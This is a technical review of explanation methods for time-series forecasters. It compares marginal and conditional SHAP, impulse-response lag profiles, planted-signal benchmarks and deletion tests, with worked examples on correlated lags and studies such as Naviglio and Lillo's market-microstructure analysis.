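Naviglio and Lillo, in their September 2026 study of prices and trades, use SHAP to decide which lags to examine and response surfaces to find the shape of their effects. For each of ten Nasdaq shares in June 2024, they computed lag profiles for the effects of past returns and past signed volumes on the next return and the next signed volume. Lag 1 dominated all four profiles. The profiles for past volumes declined more slowly than those for past returns, especially in forecasts of volume.

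They then examined lag 1 without retraining the 20-lag network. They sorted real windows into bins by the latest signed volume and averaged the forecasts in each bin, separately for windows in which the price had just risen, fallen or stayed the same. All other lags kept their observed values. The forecast return jumped between sales and purchases, then levelled off for larger trades. Averages of the actual outcomes in the same bins had broadly similar shapes, which is good evidence that the pattern was not an artifact of the network.

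These averages can mix the effect of the latest volume with the effects of other lags that vary with it. Naviglio and Lillo therefore split each average into SHAP credits. The latest volume's credit followed nearly the same curve whether or not the price had moved, so most of the difference between the three cases came from the latest return's credit.

From these shapes they built an equation for the next return, using only the latest volume and return:

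next return = a + A tanh(b × volume) + sign(volume) × [C − D tanh(c × |return|)] + noise

Here sign(volume) is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, and D is larger than C. The term in square brackets causes the switch from continuation to reversal after a large price move.

Impulse responses alone could have missed this term. If signed volume averages exactly zero, sign(volume) is zero in the mean window, a value no actual trade can have, and the impulse response to the latest return is flat. If the average is slightly above zero, the impulse response shows only the effect after a purchase. SHAP credits the return for its joint effect with volume, so it is the safer method for choosing which lags to keep.

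Naviglio and Lillo fitted a similar equation for the next signed volume, then extended both equations to 20 lags by giving older lags the same curves with steadily fading weights. Averaged over the ten shares, the models explained the following percentages of the variance in the test data:

| Model | Lags | Next return | Next signed volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear vector autoregression | 20 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
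| Neural network | 20 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Equation with the latest lag | 1 | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Equation with fading older lags | 20 | 8.5% | 9.9% |

The older lags added almost nothing for returns and 0.7 percentage points for volumes, which is consistent with the SHAP profiles. But the equation's success is stronger evidence about the market than about the network. With only the latest lag, the equation predicted returns better than the network for seven of the ten shares. For Pfizer, it explained 8.5% of the variance and the network explained 3.7%, so the two cannot be computing the same function. To test how well the equation describes the network, an analyst could fit it to the network's forecasts instead of the actual outcomes and measure the remaining difference.

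## What goes wrong when neighbouring lags are correlated?

Neighbouring values of a time series are usually similar, so a network can often take the same information from either of two lags. Suppose lags 1 and 2 have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. One forecaster outputs lag 1 and another outputs lag 2. The difference between their forecasts has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02, so they typically differ by only 0.14 standard deviations. Yet the first forecaster's lag profile is 1 at lag 1 and 0 at lag 2, while the second's is the reverse.

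When two neighbouring lags are highly correlated, a forecaster can split the weight between them in any proportion and make almost the same forecasts. Training determines the split, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the series. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of squared weights. In a linear model, that sum is 0.5 for two weights of 0.5 and 1 for a single weight of 1, so weight decay favours sharing the weight between the lags. In their volatility study, Cortesi and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each pairing of architecture and optimizer, which may explain some of the differences between the lag profiles.

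### Filling in a missing lag

Correlation also affects the values SHAP substitutes for a missing lag. For the forecaster that outputs lag 2, suppose the correlation is lowered to 0.9 and both lags equal 1 today. Marginal SHAP replaces a missing lag 2 with values drawn without regard to lag 1, and these average 0. Conditional SHAP draws them given the value of lag 1, so they average 0.9 if the lags are jointly normal.

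| Known lags | Payoff in marginal SHAP | Payoff in conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Lag 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal SHAP gives lag 1 a credit of 0 and lag 2 a credit of 1. Conditional SHAP averages what each lag adds over the two possible orders. Lag 1 adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its credit is 0.45. Lag 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.55. Lag 1 therefore gets almost half the credit even though the forecaster does not use it. This is consistent with the null-player property, which requires zero credit only for a lag that never changes the payoff. The payoff here is the expected forecast given the known lags, and knowing lag 1 changes it, even though changing lag 1 alone never changes the actual forecast.

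Averaged over many days, the conditional lag profile is 0.42 for lag 1 and 0.58 for lag 2. At a correlation of 0.99, it is 0.49 and 0.51, while the forecaster that outputs lag 1 has 0.51 and 0.49. The two forecasters from the start of this section therefore have almost identical conditional SHAP profiles, although their marginal SHAP profiles are completely different.

In a long window, conditional SHAP can spread credit over many lags that the forecaster doesn't use. Suppose the series follows x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise, and the forecaster correctly outputs 0.9 × lag 1. If lag 1 is missing, the most recent known lag is its best substitute. In a window of 100 lags that all equal 1, conditional SHAP gives 26% of the credit to lag 1, 16% to lag 2, 11% to lag 3 and 14% to lags 11 to 100 combined. A long, smooth tail in a conditional profile is therefore poor evidence that the network has a long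 memory.

Shapley measures of accuracy can behave in the same way. *MinShap* (2026) uses a chain in which each variable influences only the next and points out that a variable can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds no information once all the others are known.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers have argued about conditional and marginal SHAP since at least 2019. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but estimated them by treating the inputs as independent, which gives marginal SHAP. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that marginal SHAP is the right quantity and that trying to improve the approximation is a mistake.

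The argument for marginal SHAP is causal. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the quantities they describe. Yesterday's temperature may affect today's, but an analyst can still change the value entered for yesterday and leave today's alone. To measure the effect of some inputs, the analyst should fix their values and draw the others from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the fixed values. Marginal SHAP does this, whereas conditional SHAP mixes an input's effect with the effects of the inputs correlated with it.

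Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, where marginal SHAP came closer to the correct attributions. This is weak evidence because they defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is the formula for marginal SHAP.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's model, for example, wants to know which inputs to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset up to ten of them to their means in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But for this model, an input's marginal SHAP value is exactly the drop in log odds from resetting it to its mean, so no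 other ranking could have lowered the log odds faster. The example illustrates a use for marginal SHAP, but it isn't an independent test of it.

Conditional SHAP does better than marginal SHAP in their other example. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso regression tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest, and here it sometimes kept the wrong gene. Conditional SHAP spread the credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Marginal SHAP did about as well once they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight between correlated inputs. Estimating the conditional values took six hours, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

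The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it evaluates the model on off-distribution inputs, which the data would almost never produce. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that training doesn't constrain how a network behaves on such inputs. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every realistic input and still have different marginal SHAP values. To show this, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to stop depending on the input for sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values hardly changed. An auditor who relied on marginal SHAP could miss a bias that still operated through other inputs.

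Frye and colleagues also generated data in which 20 features normally moved together, and made outliers by moving five of them the opposite way. A detector found all the outliers, so those five features should have had the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. It combines values from different examples, and many of these combinations were themselves outliers. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP could fail in the same way on a forecaster that reacts to sudden breaks in a series, because combining values can create such breaks.

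But conditional SHAP has a serious drawback for comparing forecasters. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional SHAP values come to depend only on the data. For a forecaster that minimises squared error, the payoff v(S) becomes the expected next value given the lags in S. Two forecasters that reached this limit would have the same conditional profile even if they used different redundant lags.

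Marginal SHAP is better for finding which lags a particular network responds to, provided that the results don't mainly reflect its behaviour on unrealistic windows, while conditional SHAP is better for finding which lags carry information about the forecast. Computing both is useful because a lag with a large conditional attribution and a marginal attribution near zero is probably unused by the network but correlated with lags it does use.

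Papers don't always make clear which version they use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sensibly recommends that every paper name the version it computes.

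### Estimating conditional SHAP for a forecast

Conditional SHAP needs the distribution of the missing lags given the known ones, for every coalition. The R package shapr, by Jullum and colleagues, has several ways to estimate it:

- The Gaussian method assumes that the lags are jointly normal. It needs only their means and covariances, which makes it fast.
- The copula method keeps each lag's observed distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the dependence between lags.
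- The empirical method takes the missing values from training windows whose known lags resemble today's, and gives closer matches more weight.
- Tree-based methods group similar windows, but need a new tree for each coalition. A variational autoencoder, which is a neural network that learns to generate realistic data, can instead handle all coalitions with one model.
- Regression methods skip the sampling and predict the forecast directly from the known lags.

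To choose between these methods, an analyst can measure the average squared difference between each full forecast and the estimated payoff v(S). The correct conditional expectation would minimise this difference, so a lower value suggests a better estimate. But the minimum is unknown for real data, so the check can rank the methods without showing whether the best one is accurate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds that shapr provides no confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional importances.

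The package has a separate function for forecasts, `explain_forecast()`, which treats all lags of a variable as one player by default. An analyst who wants a lag profile has to turn this grouping off. The package's Python version lacks this function, which is inconvenient because many neural forecasters are written in Python.

Jullum and colleagues demonstrate the problem on daily temperatures, using an autoregression with two lags. For one forecast, lag 1 has a credit of −5.98 and lag 2 a credit of −4.67, relative to a baseline of 15.3. Temperatures on consecutive days are strongly correlated, so much of lag 2's credit could come from its correlation with lag 1. The similar credits therefore don't imply that the two coefficients are similar in size.

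### Is it an error to credit a redundant lag?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, argues that standard attribution methods confuse direct effects with effects that run through another lag. It tests them on three linear models:

- f₁ = b × lag 1
- f₂ = b × lag 1 + c × lag 2
- f₃ = b × lag 1 + c × (lag 1 − d × lag 2)

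For f₁ and f₂, lag 1 equals d × lag 2 plus noise. For f₃ there is no noise, so lag 1 equals d × lag 2 exactly. The term in brackets is then zero in every window, and f₃ gives the same forecasts as f₁. The preprint therefore requires lag 2 to score zero for f₁ and f₃, and above zero for f₂.

| Score of lag 2 | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the preprint | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
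| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The gradients show that the coefficients of lag 2 are 0, 0.50 and 0.25 in absolute value. The KernelSHAP scores are about 0.8 times these values, and 0.8 is the average distance of a standard normal variable from its mean. KernelSHAP therefore correctly measures the absolute value of each coefficient times the average distance of lag 2 from its mean.

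Whether 0.20 is an error for f₃ depends on the purpose of the analysis. If a faulty sensor or a sudden change in the series made lag 1 differ from d × lag 2, f₃ would respond to the difference and f₁ would not. An analyst who wants to know how the forecaster would behave after such a break therefore needs a score above zero. But a score of 0.20 is misleading if the analyst cares only about windows that follow the old pattern, because the distinction between f₁ and f₃ doesn't matter there.

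The preprint's own criterion also gives a misleading result in this example. It requires a score of zero for any lag that is independent of the forecast once all other lags are known. Since lag 1 is always d × lag 2, knowing either lag is enough to work out the forecast. Both lags would therefore need a score of zero, even though the forecast changes from day to day and depends on no other inputs.

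Only conditional SHAP credits lag 2 in f₁, although one of the preprint's theorems states that marginal SHAP does too. Marginal SHAP multiplies the lag's deviation by its coefficient, which is zero in f₁, so the lag gets no credit, as KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 confirms. The confusion may come from the word "marginal", which the preprint uses for the average forecast given the value of a single lag. In this section's terms, that average is the conditional payoff of a one-lag coalition.

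The preprint describes FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as the most promising methods because they replace a removed value with a plausible one. But FIT and WinIT missed the real effect of lag 2 in f₂, and a method that always returned zero would have scored equally well. Dynamask passed only because the preprint counts 0.01 as a detection. ShapTime made a more serious error by giving lag 2 a score of 1.27 in f₁, where lag 2 has no direct effect, either on the data or away from it.

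### How unrealistic are the altered windows?

The series x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise, scaled to have a variance of 1, illustrates how far both methods can stray from realistic windows. Neighbouring values usually differ by about 0.45. When marginal SHAP places a value from today's window next to an unrelated background value, the two typically differ by 1.41, about three times as much. Averaged over coalitions using their Shapley weights, about a third of neighbouring pairs mix the two sources, so a window of 100 lags would have about 33 mixed pairs.

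Impulse responses change only one lag, but often by much more. Given its two neighbours, a value inside the window has a variance of

(1 − 0.9²) ÷ (1 + 0.9²) = 0.105

and so a standard deviation of 0.32. If both neighbours are at their mean of 0, its expected value is also 0. Setting it to 4, the largest value in the volatility study's impulse-response profiles, puts it about 12 of these conditional standard deviations from where it should be. Even a value of 1 is about three away. Lag 1 has only one neighbour in the window, so its conditional standard deviation is larger, at 0.44, but a value of 4 is still about nine away.

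The volatility series is less extreme. The networks in that study leave about 57% of the variance unexplained, so consecutive days cannot have a correlation of 0.9. Given the preceding days, the standard deviation of a day's value is roughly √0.57 = 0.75 of its overall standard deviation, and knowing the following days as well would reduce it further on average. A change of 4 is therefore at least five conditional standard deviations. Isolated spikes this large may occasionally happen, for example when a company announces its earnings, but the training data probably contain few of them. If a response levels off near δ = 4, that could reflect extrapolation more than anything the network learned about large shocks.

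A linear forecaster doesn't have this problem, because its coefficients are the same everywhere. Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the problem arises only with both correlated inputs and a flexible model. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, then measured permutation importance. When the features were independent, linear regressions, random forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the random forests and neural networks ranked those two above others with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly.

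Shuffling one of two correlated features can exaggerate their importance because it produces pairs of values with few or no training examples nearby, where a flexible model has to extrapolate. Marginal SHAP evaluates a network on similar pairs, so it could also exaggerate the importance of correlated lags. Hooker and Mentch found that individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves for neural networks also became unreliable when features were correlated.

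### Staying closer to the data

The simplest remedy is to make smaller changes. An analyst can regress each lag on all the others and use the standard deviation of the residuals to limit how far that lag is moved. In the series above, a limit of two such standard deviations allows values between −0.65 and 0.65. Similarly, Hooker and Mentch draw each curve in their plots as solid only over the range that is plausible given the other features. This would be a useful convention for impulse-response profiles. But small changes can't show how a network reacts to large shocks.

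To study larger changes, the analyst can move the other lags to their expected values at the same time. In this series, setting lag 5 to 2 would mean, for example, setting lags 4 and 6 to 1.8 and lags 3 and 7 to 1.62. This makes the window much more plausible, but the response now combines the effects of all the lags that moved. A forecaster that outputs 0.9 × lag 1 would show a slope of 0.59 in this conditional probe of lag 5, even though it does not use lag 5.

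Another option is to replace a lag in a real window with a prediction from the other lags. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, do this with a linear regression and measure how much the forecasts or their errors change. Returning to the forecaster that outputs lag 2, with a correlation of 0.9 and both lags equal to 1, the methods compare as follows:

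| Method | Lag 1 (ignored) | Lag 2 (used) |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse response, other lag at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional probe, other lag at its expected value | 0.9 | 1 |
| Replacing the lag with its prediction | 0 | 0.1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With two lags, conditional SHAP is the average of the conditional probe, which is the change when a lag joins first, and the replacement effect, which is the change when it joins last. Replacement correctly gives zero to a lag the forecaster ignores, and it keeps the window plausible. But it measures only what a lag adds to the others, so it can make important lags look unimportant. If a forecaster averages two lags with a correlation of 0.99, replacing either one produces a change in the forecast with a standard deviation of only 0.07, even though the forecast depends entirely on those two lags.

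Cardenas and colleagues also propose filling in a missing lag with the forecaster's own one-step forecast from older values. They found this more stable than linear regression, and it identified the correct lags in most of their simulations. However, the replacement doesn't use the values that came after it, so the series can still jump at the next step. A poor forecaster also produces poor replacements.

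Replacing lags in blocks keeps the values inside each block consistent with one another. For a transformer that forecasts electricity load, Hertel and colleagues replaced whole days with 24 consecutive values from the training data. A week of hourly values has 167 neighbouring pairs, and this method can disrupt only the six that span two days. But on their artificial data, the resulting importance values still differed noticeably from the correct ones.

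Blocks help less with impulse responses. In the series above, raising five neighbouring lags to the same level is about as improbable as raising one, because both create two jumps. But a forecaster with equal weights on the five lags responds five times as strongly to the block, so a much smaller change is enough to measure the effect.

Hertel and colleagues describe their SHAPformer as true to both the model and the data. It avoids unrealistic windows, but its values are close to conditional SHAP values. If the next value depends only on lag 2, they would again be about 0.45 and 0.55, crediting a lag that the network ignores when it has the full window.

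Statisticians have developed similar remedies for permutation importance. Hooker and Mentch recommend shuffling a feature only among examples with similar values of the other features, or removing it and retraining the model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conditional version of permutation importance and knockoffs, artificial features that preserve the correlations in the data.

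Chen and colleagues suggest looking for independent factors behind the correlated inputs, because marginal and conditional SHAP agree when the inputs are independent. In the series above, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new shock, so an analyst could treat the shocks as the players. The forecast 0.9 × lag 1 then becomes

0.9 × latest shock + 0.81 × previous shock + 0.729 × the one before + …

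These coefficients are the dynamic impulse response of the series. The credits are unambiguous and every altered window is realistic, but the credits are assigned to shocks rather than lags.

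## Do the methods find the lags that are known to matter?

On real data, nobody knows which lags a trained network uses, so there is no way to check whether a lag profile is correct. Researchers therefore test attribution methods on artificial data in which only certain inputs carry information about the target. Baer (2026) points out in *xaitimesynth* that researchers have had to write their own code for planting such signals in each study. Baer's Python package plants them in time series for classifiers and scores how well a method locates them.

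### The right answer for the data or for the network?

With a planted signal, we know which lags a forecaster should use, but the trained network may use others. Suppose the next value depends only on lag 2, but the network has learned to rely on lag 1 instead. A SHAP profile that peaks at lag 1 would describe the network correctly but fail the test. If the two lags are correlated, conditional SHAP would give lag 2 part of the credit and score better, even though the network ignores that lag.

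Hertel and colleagues trained SHAPformer on artificial data and compared its importance values with SHAP values for the rule that generated the data. The two sets were close, except that SHAPformer's values understated the importance of the month. The month has a wave-shaped effect in the rule, and SHAPformer's attributions showed the same wave with much smaller swings. Either the network had learned too weak an effect, or the attributions understated what it had learned. Changing only the month in the input and recording the forecasts would help show which.

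Testing an attribution method by itself requires a model whose correct attributions are known. A linear forecaster qualifies because its coefficients give the exact SHAP values. A network also qualifies if it has few enough inputs for a computer to evaluate every coalition of them.

### Early tests on classifiers

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, ran a large early test with classifiers instead of forecasters. Each input had 50 variables over 50 time steps, filled with noise or an artificial series. They added 1 to a block of these 2,500 cells if the example belonged to one class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the other. They made 70 datasets by varying the block and the background process. They trained two kinds of LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer, and reported results for networks with accuracy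 above 95%. They then applied ten attribution methods, including DeepSHAP, Shapley value sampling and a gradient-based approximation of SHAP.

Each method was scored by precision, the share of the highlighted cells that were informative, and recall, the share of the informative cells that it highlighted. Both scores were weighted by attribution size. The architecture affected the scores more than the method did, and many results were little better than a random ranking. The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly all 50 variables at those steps, including those that were pure noise.

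This failure matters less for a forecaster with a single input series. When Ismail and colleagues fed each image of a handwritten digit to a convolutional network as one long series, the attributions were readable. The attributions became harder to interpret when the researchers split each image into several parallel series.

Ismail and colleagues proposed a two-step repair, which separates the question of when from the question of which variable:

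1. Mask all variables at one time step, recompute the attributions and add up how much they changed. This gives the time step a score.
2. For each time step with a high enough score, mask one variable at a time and score it in the same way. Multiply the two scores.

Combined with the simple gradient, the repair improved a summary score of precision and recall for the convolutional network, although the score remained far below the maximum of 1:

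| Method | Block in a fixed position | Block in a varying position |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with the two-step repair | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Low recall in this benchmark is weak evidence against a method. In the larger blocks, at least 875 cells are informative. If the background is independent standard normal noise, averaging three of them classifies 96% of the examples correctly. A network could therefore pass the 95% threshold while ignoring almost the whole block, and correct attributions would then have very low recall. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need every informative input. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, argue that precision and recall can mislead for this reason. Low precision is more worrying, because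 an accurate network is less likely to rely on noise.

### Planted lags in forecasters

Zhao and colleagues tested TempShap, their error-based version of SHAP, on forecasters. They generated windows of 24 time steps with eight variables and trained one small LSTM on 12,000 of them. The target depended on one variable only at lags 13 to 16, and on another only at lags 5 to 8. These lags are converted from the paper's numbering, which starts at the oldest value. They summarised each variable's profile by its average lag, weighted by importance. The true averages were 14.5 and 6.5. TempShap's permutation sampling gave 14.3 and 7.0, and two other Shapley estimators were also within 0.7 lags of the true averages.

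A second experiment used narrower bands, of three lags each, and compared more methods. PAX-TS changes one cell at a time by several amounts, much like an impulse response but in real windows.

| Method | Centre for the first variable | Centre for the second variable |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| TempShap, permutation sampling | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| TempShap, graph-based estimator | 14.3 | 7.7 |
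| PAX-TS | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP, which groups variables and time steps | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| A completely flat profile | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The last row is useful for comparison, because even a flat profile misses the first centre by only 2.5 lags. All the methods err towards the middle of the window. Permutation sampling's errors are about the size we would expect if between a tenth and a sixth of the importance were spread evenly over the window. For PAX-TS, the error on the second variable implies that about a third is spread this way. Some of this spread may be real, since the LSTM could have learned small weights on irrelevant lags, and these add up when absolute values are averaged.

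The test is also easier than most real problems. Zhao and colleagues made the inputs independent over time, so only the planted lags carried the information. This removed the main difficulty with correlated lags, which is that a network can use one lag in place of a similar neighbour.

To check the estimator separately from the network, they used a window of six time steps and two variables, which has only 4,096 coalitions, few enough to compute Shapley values exactly. The target was the average of one variable at lags 3 and 4, plus noise. The exact values and the permutation sampling estimates both had a centre of 3.46. A flat profile would have a centre of 3.5, so the centre alone shows very little. The close-to-zero attributions for the irrelevant cells are better evidence.

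They also applied TempShap to DLinear, a linear forecaster, on real weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data. With the forecast as the payoff, permutation sampling reproduced the closed-form SHAP values exactly. This was guaranteed, because even one random order gives exact values for a linear forecaster, but the check can still expose a biased estimator. The graph-based estimator, which considers only coalitions of related inputs, gave values that correlated with the correct ones at 0.87 to 0.99 and missed the centre by up to half a lag.

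### A lag with no direct effect

The replacement measure of Cardenas and colleagues, which they call the autorelevance function, also has a "partial" version that averages over coalitions with the Shapley weights. They tested both on series that depend on their own past, starting with

next value = 0.4 × lag 1 + 0 × lag 2 − 0.5 × lag 3 + noise

They simulated 1,000 values and kept the last 200 for testing. With a linear model given the correct three lags, the measures were large for lags 1 and 3 and close to zero for lag 2. With a two-layer LSTM given nine lags, lags 1 and 3 again stood out.

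This is a weak test of whether the measures can ignore an indirect link, because the series has hardly any indirect link at lag 2. Its autocorrelations are 0.42 at lag 1, −0.04 at lag 2 and −0.52 at lag 3, so lags 1 and 3 would also stand out on an ordinary autocorrelation chart. The test would be much harder if the last coefficient were 0.5 instead of −0.5, because lag 2 would then have an autocorrelation of 0.65 but still no direct effect.

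Their next simulation adds moving-average terms, which change the correct coefficient for lag 2. The best forecast from past values now has coefficients of 0.60, 0.28 and −0.70 on the first three lags. The measures again ranked lags 1 and 3 highest, and for the linear model they also correctly gave lag 2 a small but visible value.

In a non-linear simulation, the next value depended on lags 1, 12 and 13. For a convolutional network with a window of 48 lags, the measures were highest at exactly these three. This is the most convincing result in the study because the window included 45 other lags. For the linear model, the measures were also highest at these lags, but the software had selected a seasonal form that can use only those three. Each simulation uses a single series, so the results don't show how often the measures would fail.

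Another way to get a known answer is to build a network that displays its own coefficients. Barić and Horvatić (2026), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, introduce DCIts, which computes a coefficient for every lag in each window and forecasts with the weighted sum. They tested it on forecasting data from an earlier benchmark by Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021), *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*. In one dataset, each series depends on its own lags 3 and 7 with coefficients of 0.5. For one of these series, DCIts learned 0.499 and 0.501, averaged over five training runs. In another dataset, a series depends on lags 3, 4 and 8 of a different series, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. DCIts learned 0.09, 0.07 and 0.82.

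These are the network's own coefficients, so the experiment doesn't test SHAP, but DCIts would be well suited to testing it. On the first dataset, the coefficients barely change between windows, which makes the forecaster almost linear, so its SHAP profile should have two bars of about 0.5. Any other large bar would point to a problem with the attribution method or to odd behaviour by the forecaster on unrealistic windows.

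The closest test of impulse-response profiles with a planted lag is the threshold system of Kuskova and colleagues. Their lag-specific curves showed the strongest effect at the correct lag, but also weaker effects at two irrelevant lags.

### Two copies of the same information

Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when two inputs can replace each other. They gave an LSTM two equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the target, plus six irrelevant variables. Masking both copies raises the error, and they measured how much of this rise each method credited to the pair.

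| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | Masking one cell at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

Masking one copy at a time gives the pair too little credit, as with the two identical lags in the section on the Shapley formula. With a correlation of 0.20, the results varied so much between random seeds (standard deviations of 47 and 32 percentage points) that the difference in the last row means little.

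The credit also depends on the choice of players. When Zhao and colleagues treated each variable's whole history as one player, the exact Shapley values gave the pair about three and a half times its joint effect. They suggest that removing an entire history while keeping its near-copy creates input windows far from the training data.

### Deletion tests

On real data, researchers often use a deletion test instead of planted signals. They rank the inputs by importance, mask the highest-ranked ones step by step, and record how quickly the model's output or accuracy changes. A fast change is supposed to mean the ranking is good, but the result depends heavily on what replaces the masked values.

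If a forecaster computes lag 1 + 3 × lag 2, and lag 1 is 5 and lag 2 is 1, then setting lag 1 to zero lowers the forecast by 5 and setting lag 2 to zero lowers it by 3. A test that masks lags with zeros therefore favours SHAP with a baseline of zero, which ranks lag 1 first. If the mask adds random noise instead, the same noise moves the forecast three times as much through lag 2, so the test favours the gradient, which ranks lag 2 first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear models in general, a zero mask favours methods such as integrated gradients, which multiply the coefficient by the value, and a noise mask favours the gradient.

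For the same reason, masking with the mean favours SHAP with the mean as its baseline. In a linear forecaster, each SHAP value is exactly the change that the mask causes, as in the loan example of Chen and colleagues. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) reports the same effect for image classifiers, where deletion and insertion scores were best when the attributions used the same baselines as the test. (An insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores the highest-ranked parts first.)

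TempShap's deletion test shows how much this can matter for forecasters. Zhao and colleagues used three datasets, three architectures and three random seeds, for a total of 27 runs. They masked the input cells in steps of 10%, replacing them first with the training mean and then with the value expected from the remaining cells under a joint normal distribution. The table counts the runs in which TempShap's ranking did better than each rival's.

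| Comparison | Mean mask | Conditional mask |
|---|---|---|
| Signed credits against PAX-TS | 24 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Signed credits against masking one cell at a time | 26 of 27 | 11 of 27 |
| Absolute credits against PAX-TS | 16 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Absolute credits against masking one cell at a time | 16 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

The large advantage of the signed credits disappears when the mask changes. Poor replacement values explain only part of this. On the electricity-transformer data, the conditional mask's replacement values were sometimes less accurate than the plain mean. But even without that dataset, the signed credits beat masking one cell at a time in only 5 of 18 runs.

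Part of the advantage under the mean mask came from the cells left unmasked. The signed ranking first masks the cells that reduce the error, so those that increase it remain, and halfway through the test the forecasts can be worse than with every cell masked. This improves the score but doesn't show that the ranking found the lags the network uses most. A ranking by absolute credits, which is closer to a lag profile, depends much less on the mask.

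Zhao and colleagues leave the cause of the reversal open, but redundancy could produce it. Suppose a forecaster outputs

0.5 × lag 1 + 0.5 × lag 2 + 0.3 × lag 3

where all lags have variance 1, lags 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.99, and lag 3 is unrelated to both. Marginal SHAP ranks lag 3 last. Masking lag 1 with its mean changes the forecast by 0.5 in a typical window, more than the 0.3 from masking lag 3. But a conditional mask rebuilds lag 1 almost perfectly from lag 2, so the change is only 0.07, and a ranking that starts with lag 3 does better at the first step. Both tests are correct about the effect of their own mask.

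Experiments on other kinds of data also show that deletion tests can mislead. Šimić and colleagues saw a time-series classifier's predicted probability drop from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the changed values were relevant. They compared 23 masks, and none worked best for every network and dataset. Picard and colleagues tried masks on images and found none that both removed the information and kept the images realistic.

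Retraining the network on masked data avoids giving it unfamiliar inputs, but the new network may rely on a redundant input instead of the masked one. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) checked this on handwritten digits, where black is a natural mask because the black background carries no information. Neither masking with the mean nor retraining gave the same accuracy curve as masking with black.

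A direct comparison with planted signals gives even stronger reason to doubt deletion scores. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) added a level shift, pulse, wave or trend to a random stretch of noise and trained two kinds of convolutional classifier to tell a weak or short pattern from a strong or long one. They then scored three attribution methods by deletion and by how well they located the pattern. The two scores correlated only weakly and often differed on which class had the better attributions. Some disagreement is legitimate because a network might rely on only part of the pattern, but a good deletion score can't replace a test with planted signals.

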